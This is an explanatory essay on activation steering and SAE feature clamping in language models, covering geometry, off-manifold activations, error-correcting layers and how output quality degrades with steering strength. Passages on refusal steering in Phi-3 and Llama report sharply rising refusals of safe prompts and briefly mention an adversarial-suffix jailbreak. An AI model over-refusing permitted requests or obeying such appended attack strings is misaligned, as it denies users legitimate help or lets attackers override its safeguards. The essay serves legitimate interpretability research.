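The most obvious change is in length. Take an activation $x$ with a norm of 15, about what Louapre measured in Llama, and a feature that is off. If its decoder direction $d$ has length one and is at right angles to $x$, clamping the feature to $c$ gives an activation of length

$$\lVert x + c\,d \rVert = \sqrt{15^2 + c^2}.$$

| Clamp | New length | Change of direction | Original part after rescaling |
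|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 28° | 88% |
| 15 | 21 | 45° | 71% |
| 48 | 50 | 73° | 30% |

The last column accounts for the normalisation at the start of each layer, which shrinks the whole vector back to a standard length. After a clamp of 8, which is close to Louapre's best setting, the original activation keeps 88% of the length it would have without the clamp. After a clamp of 48, close to ten times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum, it keeps only 30%, and most of what the next layer receives is the clamped feature. The middle row isn't extreme for the field, since Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often needs a norm similar to or larger than the activation's.

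Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are roughly at right angles. At any angle, pushing an activation $x$ by $c$ along a unit direction $d$ gives a squared length of $\lVert x \rVert^2 + 2c\,(x \cdot d) + c^2$. If $x$ has length 15 and $x \cdot d$ is −4, a push of 8 gives $225 - 64 + 64 = 225$, so the length stays the same. The activation has still turned by about 31 degrees, which checking its norm would not reveal.

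Clamping can also push a feature outside its normal range without making the activation much longer. Suppose a weak feature never rises above 0.5 on ordinary text. Clamping it to 5, ten times its maximum, lengthens the activation only from 15 to 15.8, but any part of a later layer that reads this feature still receives a value that never occurred in training. Such values are common in interpretability research. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

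A clamped value can be within a feature's normal range but wrong for the context. The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama reaches 4.77 on real text, so a clamp at 3 is well within its range, and it lengthens a typical activation by only 2%. But the feature would normally be off on a token in the middle of a Python function. Clamping it there produces an activation that combines programming with the Eiffel Tower in a way found in hardly any text.

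Even in a suitable context, a single feature is rarely active alone. Templeton and colleagues suspected that clamps have to be so strong because related features are absent. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that combinations matter in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took real activations from GPT-2 small and replaced each active SAE feature with another that is active about as often, keeping the strengths. The resulting artificial activations had realistic features and strengths, but the features were combined arbitrarily. They then moved each real activation towards the artificial one built from it, in steps of 0.5, and recorded when the final layer's output changed most sharply.

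| Moving towards | Average step of sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Features with matched rarity and strength | 49.6 |
| The same, with matched angles between features | 43.5 |
| A random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

When features were combined arbitrarily, the average was closer to the one for random points than to the one for real activations. Choosing features whose decoder directions were at realistic angles to the strongest one removed most of the gap, though partly because the targets were nearer. A further test still found a difference. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the final layer, and these plateaus were less pronounced around both kinds of artificial activation. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a bag of features. A clamp that raises one feature without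 adjusting the others does not account for whatever structure connects them.

If part of the region is curved, a small straight push stays close to it, but a large one leaves it simply because the push is straight. On a circle of radius 10, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 outside the circle, a step of 5 ends 1.2 outside, and a step of 10 ends 4.1 outside. For short steps, the gap grows with the square of the step's length. Two studies compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve: *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) on tasks such as counting forward through the days of the week, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) on number distributions. In both, the straight paths took the model's output distributions further from the intended ones.

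Finally, a clamp holds a feature at the same value on every token of a long answer. The Eiffel Tower feature is normally off on almost every token, and even in a travel guide it rises and falls. Attention layers combine information from all of these positions, so under a clamp they receive the same signal hundreds of times. Each activation could pass every test above, and the sequence would still be unlike any that ordinary text produces. None of the measures described here would detect this, because they all work on one activation at a time.

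### Hard cases

The definition is difficult to apply to some activations, such as one in which every feature is within its normal range but the combination cannot occur. For example, a feature for the first word of a document might be active together with one for the end of a long quotation. Grant and colleagues give a simple geometrical version. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives the point $(r, r)$. Each coordinate is within its natural range, but the point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% farther than the edge. They show that exchanging coordinates between natural points eventually produces a point outside the shape, unless the shape is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

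In principle, the definition by Xu and colleagues handles this case correctly as long as $M_l$ excludes the combination, but in practice such combinations are very hard to detect. In one version of their benchmark, Liu and Chen spread a planted pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination was abnormal. Their detector restricts the later layers to values seen in natural runs and measures how much of the answer disappears. In the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when it limited each neuron separately. A version that also compared whole patterns of neurons with similar natural ones scored 0.73 or more in most of these settings, but only 0.48 on the pronoun task with Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen describe the problem as open.

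A riddle in medieval Latin may produce an activation far from almost everything in a sample of web text. This activation belongs to the reachable set, since a text produced it, but not to the high-probability region. If the model answers the riddle well, the prompt is also a stably handled input, and its activation can fall within the fraction $\delta$ that the definition allows to lie far from $M_l$. A large distance therefore means that an activation is rare, not necessarily that the model will handle it badly. A filter that pulled every distant activation back towards the average would also interfere with legitimate but unusual text.

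Some departures from the manifold have no effect. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(x + v) = Wx$, so adding $v$ can move the activation arbitrarily far from the manifold without changing the result. In a real transformer, adding $v$ would also have to leave the normalisation and every other layer that reads the residual stream unaffected. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless, in contrast to pernicious ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs do not. They measured three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and found that all three produced activations outside the natural distribution. Some still gave the intended behaviour with high accuracy.

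### Errors of equal size

Research on SAE errors tests more directly whether distance predicts the effect on the output. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than the random points did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because equally distant replacements might be expected to do similar harm. Dropping the SAE error during steering therefore changes the model's predictions even if the clamp itself has no effect.

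Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about two million tokens and got the same result, but argued that the random points were a poor baseline. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim generated pairs of random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. These errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but less consistent at other layers, and they don't explain why.

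This makes the SAE errors easier to explain, but it complicates the idea that output degrades more the farther an activation is from the manifold. An error with no preferred direction lies largely in directions where natural activations hardly vary. By Mahalanobis distance, it moves the activation farther than an error that follows the natural variation, yet it changes the predictions less. One likely reason is that the model makes little use of those directions. Another is that the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they got worse. Moving an activation along a direction of natural variation may make it resemble an activation from a different text, in which case the predictions should change.

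Unlike noise, SAE errors are also partly systematic. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm from the original activation. The unpredictable part may be a different kind of error that the SAE itself introduces.

In another experiment, closer to clamping, Lee and Heimersheim chose SAE features that were inactive in a text and added their decoder directions at lengths from 0 to about 100. These pushes always changed the predictions more than equally long pushes in directions chosen uniformly at random. Some SAEs' features had more effect than the covariance-matched directions and others had less. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per token had the most effect. The effect of a clamp therefore depends on its direction as well as how far it moves the activation.

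## How an off-manifold state turns into degraded text

A clamp changes activations at one layer, and the later layers turn that change into words. The next layer's normalisation shrinks everything except the clamped feature. Attention and MLP layers then work on inputs unlike those they had in training, and the change carries through to the final token scores. The model also predicts each new token from text that includes the badly chosen ones before it. Researchers have measured the effect on the final scores directly, but the account of what happens inside attention layers rests mostly on arithmetic.

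### Normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation

For the activation of length 15 in the earlier example, normalisation shrinks the original contents to 15/17 (88%) of their usual size after a clamp of 8, and to 15/50 (30%) after a clamp of 48. The clamped feature is 8/17 (47%) as long as the whole input in the first case and 48/50 (96%) in the second. The two percentages in each case add up to more than 100% because perpendicular lengths combine by their squares.

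Losing 12% of every other feature is probably often harmless, but it can matter because neurons in MLP layers have thresholds. *stefanhex's shortform*, a page of research notes by Stefan Heimersheim, gives an example. GPT-2 has stored facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps, so to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". Suppose one neuron adds three signals, each of strength 1, and switches on when the sum exceeds 2.5, so that any two signals alone are too weak to activate it.

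| Clamp | Sum of the three signals | "Basketball" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | On |
| 8 | 2.6 | On |
| 15 | 2.1 | Off |
| 48 | 0.9 | Off |

The model loses the fact somewhere between 8 and 15, even if the clamped feature has nothing to do with sport. The rescaling follows from the formula for normalisation. But the neuron is a made-up example, and it is still a guess that real models lose facts this way under a clamp.

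Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, come closest to testing the idea. They steered seven models by turning each activation towards a concept direction and separately changing its length. Their strongest setting turned activations to about 46 degrees from the concept direction. This left the rest of the activation at 71% of the total length, as a clamp of 15 does. At that setting, making the activation 20% longer always gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. The extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the concept's effect.

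Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept in an activation of fixed length leaves too little room for other information. This is hard to accept as it stands, because normalisation gives the next layer the same input whether or not the activation is 20% longer. The extra length does reduce the effect of later layers' outputs, since adding a vector of the same size changes a longer vector's direction less. So the result may mean that later layers respond to a strongly steered activation by adding something harmful, and that a longer activation limits the harm.

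### Attention and MLP layers on unfamiliar inputs

An attention layer gives each earlier token a score, based on how well its vector matches what the current token's vector is looking for. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. Suppose a clamp adds $c\,d$ at every position, and all the activations are about equally long. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = k^2\left(x_i^{\top} A\, x_j + c\, d^{\top} A\, x_j\right) + \text{terms that are the same for every } j,$$

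where $A$ contains the layer's learned weights and $k$ is the shrinkage from normalisation. The last terms have no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The first term is the ordinary match between the two tokens. Because both vectors have shrunk, it falls to 78% of its usual size after a clamp of 8 and to 9% after a clamp of 48. The second term is the match with the clamped feature as the query, and it is the same for every token $i$. Under an extreme clamp, a pronoun's attention would therefore depend very little on which noun it refers to, and every position would attend to much the same places. Many current models also make $A$ depend on the distance between tokens, so the cancellation is only approximate. All of this is inferred from the formula, not measured.

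MLP neurons can also switch on when they shouldn't. If the basketball neuron's weights overlap slightly with the clamped direction, each unit of the push might add 0.2 to the neuron's input. A clamp of 8 then adds 1.6, or 1.4 after rescaling. "Michael" and "sport" add another 1.8. The total is 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the neuron switches on for Michael Phelps as well.

Most current models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, one of which first passes through a threshold-like function. A formula in *pre MLP steering*, a researcher's blog post, splits the response to a small push into two parts that both depend on the token, so the same push can have a large effect on one token and almost none on another. The post tested whether this explained why a Gemma model barely responded to steering, but the relevant quantities were about as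 large in Gemma as in the comparison model. When the push is large, the changes in the two projections also multiply each other, an effect the formula omits.

Changing which neurons are active does not necessarily harm the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activation for one prompt towards the activation for another. Hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off in the process, yet the output typically changed sharply only once. The number of neurons that switch would therefore be a poor measure of damage.

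### Why small pushes do little

Janiak and colleagues call the areas between sharp changes stable regions. These regions don't appear in models with random weights, and their boundaries sharpen with more training and in larger models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already described these regions as plateaus in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the cause in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation at that token from the first prompt's value to the second's. For some pairs, the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output, then switched abruptly and stayed close to the second's. The more layers the signal passed through, the flatter these plateaus became and the steeper the switch.

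Holding the outputs of the attention layers fixed made little difference to the plateaus, but holding those of the MLP layers fixed removed them completely. A version of the model without normalisation still had plateaus. So the MLP layers, whose thresholds make them vulnerable to large pushes, also absorb small ones, at least in GPT-2 Large and for changes between two real activations.

If an activation is a sum of a few features, a point halfway between two activations contains the features of both, which is more than ordinary text would activate at once. Heimersheim argues that the path between them should therefore leave the natural distribution. Yet in these experiments, the output stays close to that of one of the two prompts for most of the path. An activation can be off-manifold without visibly damaging the output, because the later layers may process it much like an ordinary one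 nearby.

How far a push can go before the output changes depends on its direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations towards single directions and mixtures of two, keeping the activations' length fixed. They recorded the angle at which a late layer's activation changed by more than a set threshold, and used an exponent $p$ to compare mixtures with single directions. When $p = 2$, a mixture reaches the threshold at the same distance as either direction alone, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. When $p$ is above 2, the mixture has to go further.

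| Directions | Average $p$ |
|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 |
| Main components of natural variation | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The SAE result comes from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, while the result for concept directions held in six models. A clamp pushes along a single decoder direction, and the network responds most readily to that kind of push. The advantage is small, though, because with an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to go only about 5% further than either one alone for the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the pattern as a sign that networks correct noise while preserving features, but they note that a mechanism for returning activations to a manifold could also produce plateaus.

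A perturbation that breaks a plateau doesn't necessarily degrade the text. When activations in Gemma were turned 30 degrees towards poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a readable story about a man too poor to buy food. A clamp of 8 in the running example turns the activation by 28 degrees. Angles in different models and layers aren't strictly comparable, but the Gemma result shows that a turn of this size can change the meaning and leave the grammar intact.

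### Layers that push back

Later layers also appear to correct unusual activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared natural activations in three open models with artificial ones, some of which had the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Natural activations generally grow longer as they pass through the layers, but at many layers the artificial ones shrank. After several more layers, they grew at nearly the natural rate.

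Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the network moves unusual activations back towards natural regions, which they call basins. This is their interpretation of a measured change in length. Even an activation that returned completely could settle in the wrong basin and lose its original meaning. They think steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and fails if the push stops short of the new basin or goes past it.

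*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) describes a more specific correction. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition to the residual stream pointed partly against the previous layer's addition. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation. The later layer cancelled some directions of the earlier addition almost entirely and strengthened others by about half. GPT-2 has plateaus but doesn't show this correction, so the correction can't be the general cause of plateaus.

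When Patrawala and colleagues doubled what a layer adds, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but this correction began to weaken beyond double. They suggest that a push may have to exceed what the next layer can cancel, which would explain why Templeton and colleagues had to clamp features so far above their usual maximum. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test this with a clamp, and multiplying everything a layer adds is a different intervention from raising one feature.

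Normalisation limits how much the later layers can correct a clamp. It fixes the length of each layer's input, which limits the size of the layer's output. A clamp can be arbitrarily large, so a large enough one will exceed the largest correction the later layers can make together.

### The push reaches the token scores

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens then. If steering adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream $h$, the final token scores are

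$$y(\alpha) = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big),$$

where $W$ is the unembedding and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. Because each layer normalises its input, $R(\alpha)$ stays below a fixed size. As $\alpha$ grows, $h$ and $R(\alpha)$ become negligible next to $\alpha v$, and the scores approach

$$W\,\mathrm{norm}(v).$$

The formula no longer depends on the prompt. The scores would be the same for a question about spreadsheets as for one about the sky, and the same at every later position in the answer, so if the model always picks the top token, it repeats that token indefinitely. The proof covers any fixed direction, so it also applies to a clamp, which for large values adds almost the same vector at every token.

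Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven language models, using difference-of-means vectors. As they increased the coefficient, most words related to the concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept rising and eventually dominated. At a raw coefficient of 200, the most likely tokens for a "math" vector included "algebra", "infinite" and "geometric", and those for a "medical" vector included "clinical" and "patients". In some settings the most likely token was instead a hyphen or a full stop, and the text degenerated without being about the concept. The models' ability to predict real text stopped getting worse at very high coefficients, as expected once the output no longer depends on the input.

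This limit explains the most extreme failures, but text can break down well before it is reached. If the Eiffel Tower direction alone had determined the scores in Louapre's experiment, the collapsed output should have consisted of tokens such as "lump" and "stalk", which score highly when the unembedding is applied directly to that direction. The model wrote "E E E E" instead. "E" looks like the beginning of "Eiffel", which suggests that the later layers were still turning the feature into tower-related output when the text collapsed. A clamp can therefore cause repetition through those layers without overwhelming them.

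### How bad output feeds on itself

Repetition can reinforce itself through what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. After "E E E", such a head favours another "E". Each repetition adds another example to copy, so the pattern should get stronger even if the clamp stays the same. Louapre's improvement from a repetition penalty and a lower temperature fits this explanation but is only indirect evidence that repetition reinforces itself under a clamp.

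There is better evidence that a brief disturbance can affect a whole answer. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token position of its response towards refusal. The model refused to answer, and its activations at later tokens were mostly in the refusal basin without further steering. The words already written and the stored activation at the steered token could both have carried the effect forward, and the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

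McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the text more directly in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while adding the decoder direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered with a feature for body positions, it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law, which is about light.

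Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted explicitly in 7.4% of its steered answers, and 3.8% of all answers both restarted and improved. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of their answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The judging model counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed an answer that returned to the subject without comment. The difference between models could come from size, architecture or training.

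To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers into the same model with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% with steering on, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with about half with steering on. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't have to detect anything unusual in its activations.

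Good text helps as well. For 447 answers that had recovered, they gave the steered model different openings and scored how relevant the continuation was:

| Text before the steered continuation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The push was the same in all three cases, so these differences must come from the context. They show that feedback works in both directions for staying on topic, but they don't show this for repetition. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary text, or from something inside the model that counteracts the push.

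Some internal features seem to contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that didn't. Clamping these features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while clamping random features of similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. Instructing the model to stop and return to the subject raised the share with a restart to 31.7%. Recovery was most common when the push was slightly weaker than the one at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100. At higher strengths, the output became too repetitive to recover.

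### Kinds of failure

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses concept, instruction and fluency scores, which can separate several kinds of bad output, but not all. The marks below are those expected from the scores' definitions.

| Failure | Example | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "E E E E" | Low | Low | Low |
| Word salad | Varied words that form no sentences | Varies | Low | Low |
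| Topic fixation | Body positions in place of probability | High | Low | High |
| Ignored instructions | A refusal to explain why the sky is blue | Varies | Low | High |
| Wrong facts | An invented error message for correct code | High | High | High |

Repetition and word salad can receive the same rating, but counting repeated phrases distinguishes them. They may have different causes. Repetition follows naturally when a few tokens score much higher than the rest. Word salad requires scores that keep changing from token to token without fitting the sentence, which might happen if attention no longer found the right earlier words. The experiments on token scores support the explanation for repetition, but the explanation for word salad is a guess.

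A model can fixate on a topic or ignore instructions without the network malfunctioning. An activation that lands in the basin for another subject, or for refusal, can produce good text that doesn't answer the question. This effect is close to what a researcher wants from steering, but too strong or in the wrong place. McKenzie and colleagues found it at steering strengths that still allowed the model to recover.

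Wrong facts are the hardest failure to notice, since none of the three scores measures truth. They can also be the intended effect, as with the clamped feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet. A mistake unrelated to the clamped feature is better evidence of damage. Clamping a bridge feature is expected to make a model claim to be a bridge, but if the model also gets Michael Jordan's sport wrong, the clamp has probably disturbed something else. Finding such mistakes requires a separate knowledge test, such as the MMLU exam questions that Aparin and Gaintseva gave their steered models.

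## How the damage grows with steering strength

Measured output quality usually stays almost level under weak steering, then falls more and more steeply as strength increases, and finally levels off at a minimum. The strength at which it starts to fall depends on the model, the feature and the measure. Researchers have plotted these curves for exam questions, grades from a judging model and the probabilities of prepared answers. One group has also fitted the curves with a formula that treats the fall as a result of leaving the activation manifold.

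### Accuracy on exam questions

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social biases and political views, steering each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. At every setting, the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable.

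The post doesn't define the unit for these strengths, but it cites Templeton and colleagues for the method, who measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the unit is the same, the setting of 10 that made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was twice the upper limit of the safe range.

Surprisingly, one range suits all 29 features, even though the same multiple can push different features by very different amounts. The researchers tested only nine strengths over such a wide span that they could easily have missed moderate differences between features. The accuracy figures are also noisy, because they estimated each one from ten sampled answers per question, so a small loss inside the range could be hidden. They steered the question along with the answer, so some of the errors may come from the model misreading the question.

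Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) also object, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, that a feature that does nothing would leave accuracy unchanged too, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that steering works inside the range. But some of the 29 features did have large effects at strengths that left exam results more or less intact. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and moving one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%.

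They also had unintended effects. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Stable MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that steering has changed only its target. Not every feature had this problem. One for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% at a strength of 5, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

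### A refusal feature and a control

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted which SAE features at layer 6 were active during its refusal. They then clamped each of the 52 candidates to a value of 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the feature that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

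The main tests used clamps of 10 and 12, in raw units. Besides MMLU, the benchmarks were TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves step by step. All scores are percentages.

| Clamp | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
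| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Going from 10 to 12 gained about 5 points in refusals of harmful prompts and cost 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers of a model steered to refuse, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. The model attempted the questions but got many wrong, in mathematics as much as in subjects that might sound dangerous. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. One would expect answers to depend less on the question as steering approaches the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, in which steering alone determines the output. At 36%, though, the model still scored clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

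The SAE's reconstruction did not cause the damage either. When the researchers ran the model with the reconstruction but no clamp, it scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to the original model's scores.

To test whether the losses were specific to safety, O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a feature for Western philosophy. The model brought up philosophy in answer to unrelated prompts, and its benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, it credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic that first appeared 30 years after his death. The sentences still read as English, so factual accuracy can suffer well before the text breaks down.

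The philosophy feature also disrupted refusals. In the sample of 250 prompts, the unsteered model refused about 58% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the safe ones. With the philosophy feature at 12, it refused 34% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. But a classifier counted the refusals, and it may have mistaken some philosophical digressions for refusals.

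A single control feature is limited evidence, but it makes it unlikely that refusal is uniquely entangled with general ability. The size of the clamp doesn't determine the damage by itself. In the same experiments, the model still scored 76.9% on GSM8K with the runner-up refusal feature clamped to 12, more than twice its score with the first feature at 12. The SAE's decoder directions all have the same length, so the two clamps moved the activations about equally far wherever the features were otherwise off.

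Clamping both features to 12 lowered MMLU to 26.0%, close to guessing, and GSM8K to 8.3%. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, the combined push is about 17 units long. Clamping both features to 4 lowered MMLU by only 3 points and raised GSM8K by 2. It also cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack, which appends a computer-generated string to a harmful request, from 54% to 13%. Steering can therefore change behaviour substantially before it does much damage, at least when the behaviour needs only a small push.

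### Long answers fail first

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with more clamp values, which show the shape of the decline more clearly. These are the results for one of two refusal features, again in percentages.

| Clamp | Harmful prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
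| 2.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Each further increase in the clamp value adds fewer refusals than the last and lowers the MMLU score by more. On GSM8K, the model clamped at values up to 2 solves about as many problems as it does without clamping, but at 3 it solves almost none.

The length of the answers may explain the difference. An MMLU answer is one letter, whereas a maths solution can run to a hundred tokens, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If each token had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 100-token solution would succeed 37% of the time; at 3%, it would succeed only 5% of the time. A small increase in the error rate per token could therefore cause a sharp drop in the maths score. This feature may also interfere with arithmetic more than with recalling facts, and the scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

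How wide the safe range appears depends on the test. A clamp of 2.5 lowers the MMLU score by 9 points, which some users might accept. The same clamp lowers the GSM8K score by 18 points, and at 3 nearly all of that score is lost. The range of −5 to 5 in Claude 3 Sonnet is based on multiple-choice questions, so it may be too wide for tasks that need long answers.

With the second Llama feature at 4, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.18%, far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so the model must have mostly stopped giving answers that the scoring could recognise. At the same setting, the classifier still counted 88% of the model's responses to harmful prompts as refusals. Some of these may have been broken text, which would make strong steering look safer than it is.

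### Grading the text

Unlike exam scores, AxBench scores measure whether the output shows the target concept. They combine marks for concept, instruction and fluency, which Louapre later borrowed for the Eiffel Tower experiment. Wu and colleagues ran AxBench on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering each at two layers. For every concept, the model answered ten instructions at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result, so that a strength couldn't be chosen because it happened to do well on the test instructions.

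For SAE features, they added the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a steering factor and the feature's maximum activation, instead of clamping the feature. The table gives the average harmonic mean of the three scores, out of 2.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
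| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns its steering direction from example answers, partly by making those answers more likely. It performed almost as well as prompting on the smaller model at layer 10, but much worse than prompting in the other settings.

An average of 0.17 is very low for a score that can reach 2. Only answers with a zero on at least one mark can score below 1, so if the average runs over individual answers, as Louapre's did, more than four in five SAE-steered answers got such a zero, even at the best strength for each concept.

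Some of these zeros don't reflect damage, because an answer that never mentions the concept also gets a zero. This can happen because the feature matches its label poorly. Wu and colleagues took the labels from an automatic pipeline, and say its shallow labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The ranking is therefore less informative about off-manifold damage than the curves for different strengths.

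In those curves, the instruction score fell steadily with strength for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, as in the Eiffel Tower Llama, but mostly kept rising at the later layers. A plausible reason is that a push near the end of the network has fewer layers left to disrupt and acts more directly on the token scores. The model could keep producing words related to the concept after it had stopped following the instruction. If so, a high concept score at a late layer is poor evidence that the model is still working properly.

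### How narrow the range can be

Averages over hundreds of concepts can hide how abruptly a single feature changes. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, and their report includes step-by-step results for several features.

One feature, at layer 15, responds to text about the health effects of coffee. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a coefficient of 5, it completed the sentence with coffee, as intended. At 6, it began with a cup of hot tea and mentioned coffee only afterwards. At 8, which is 1.6 times the coefficient that worked, it still began with tea, and its grammar started to fail.

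Weak steering can have equally odd effects. Steering with a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. At strength 2, the favourite became tennis. Ronge and colleagues find the switch to soccer hard to explain. It may be partly an accident, because the test used one random seed and some randomness in word choice, and any disturbance that displaces baseball could let the next most popular sport take its place.

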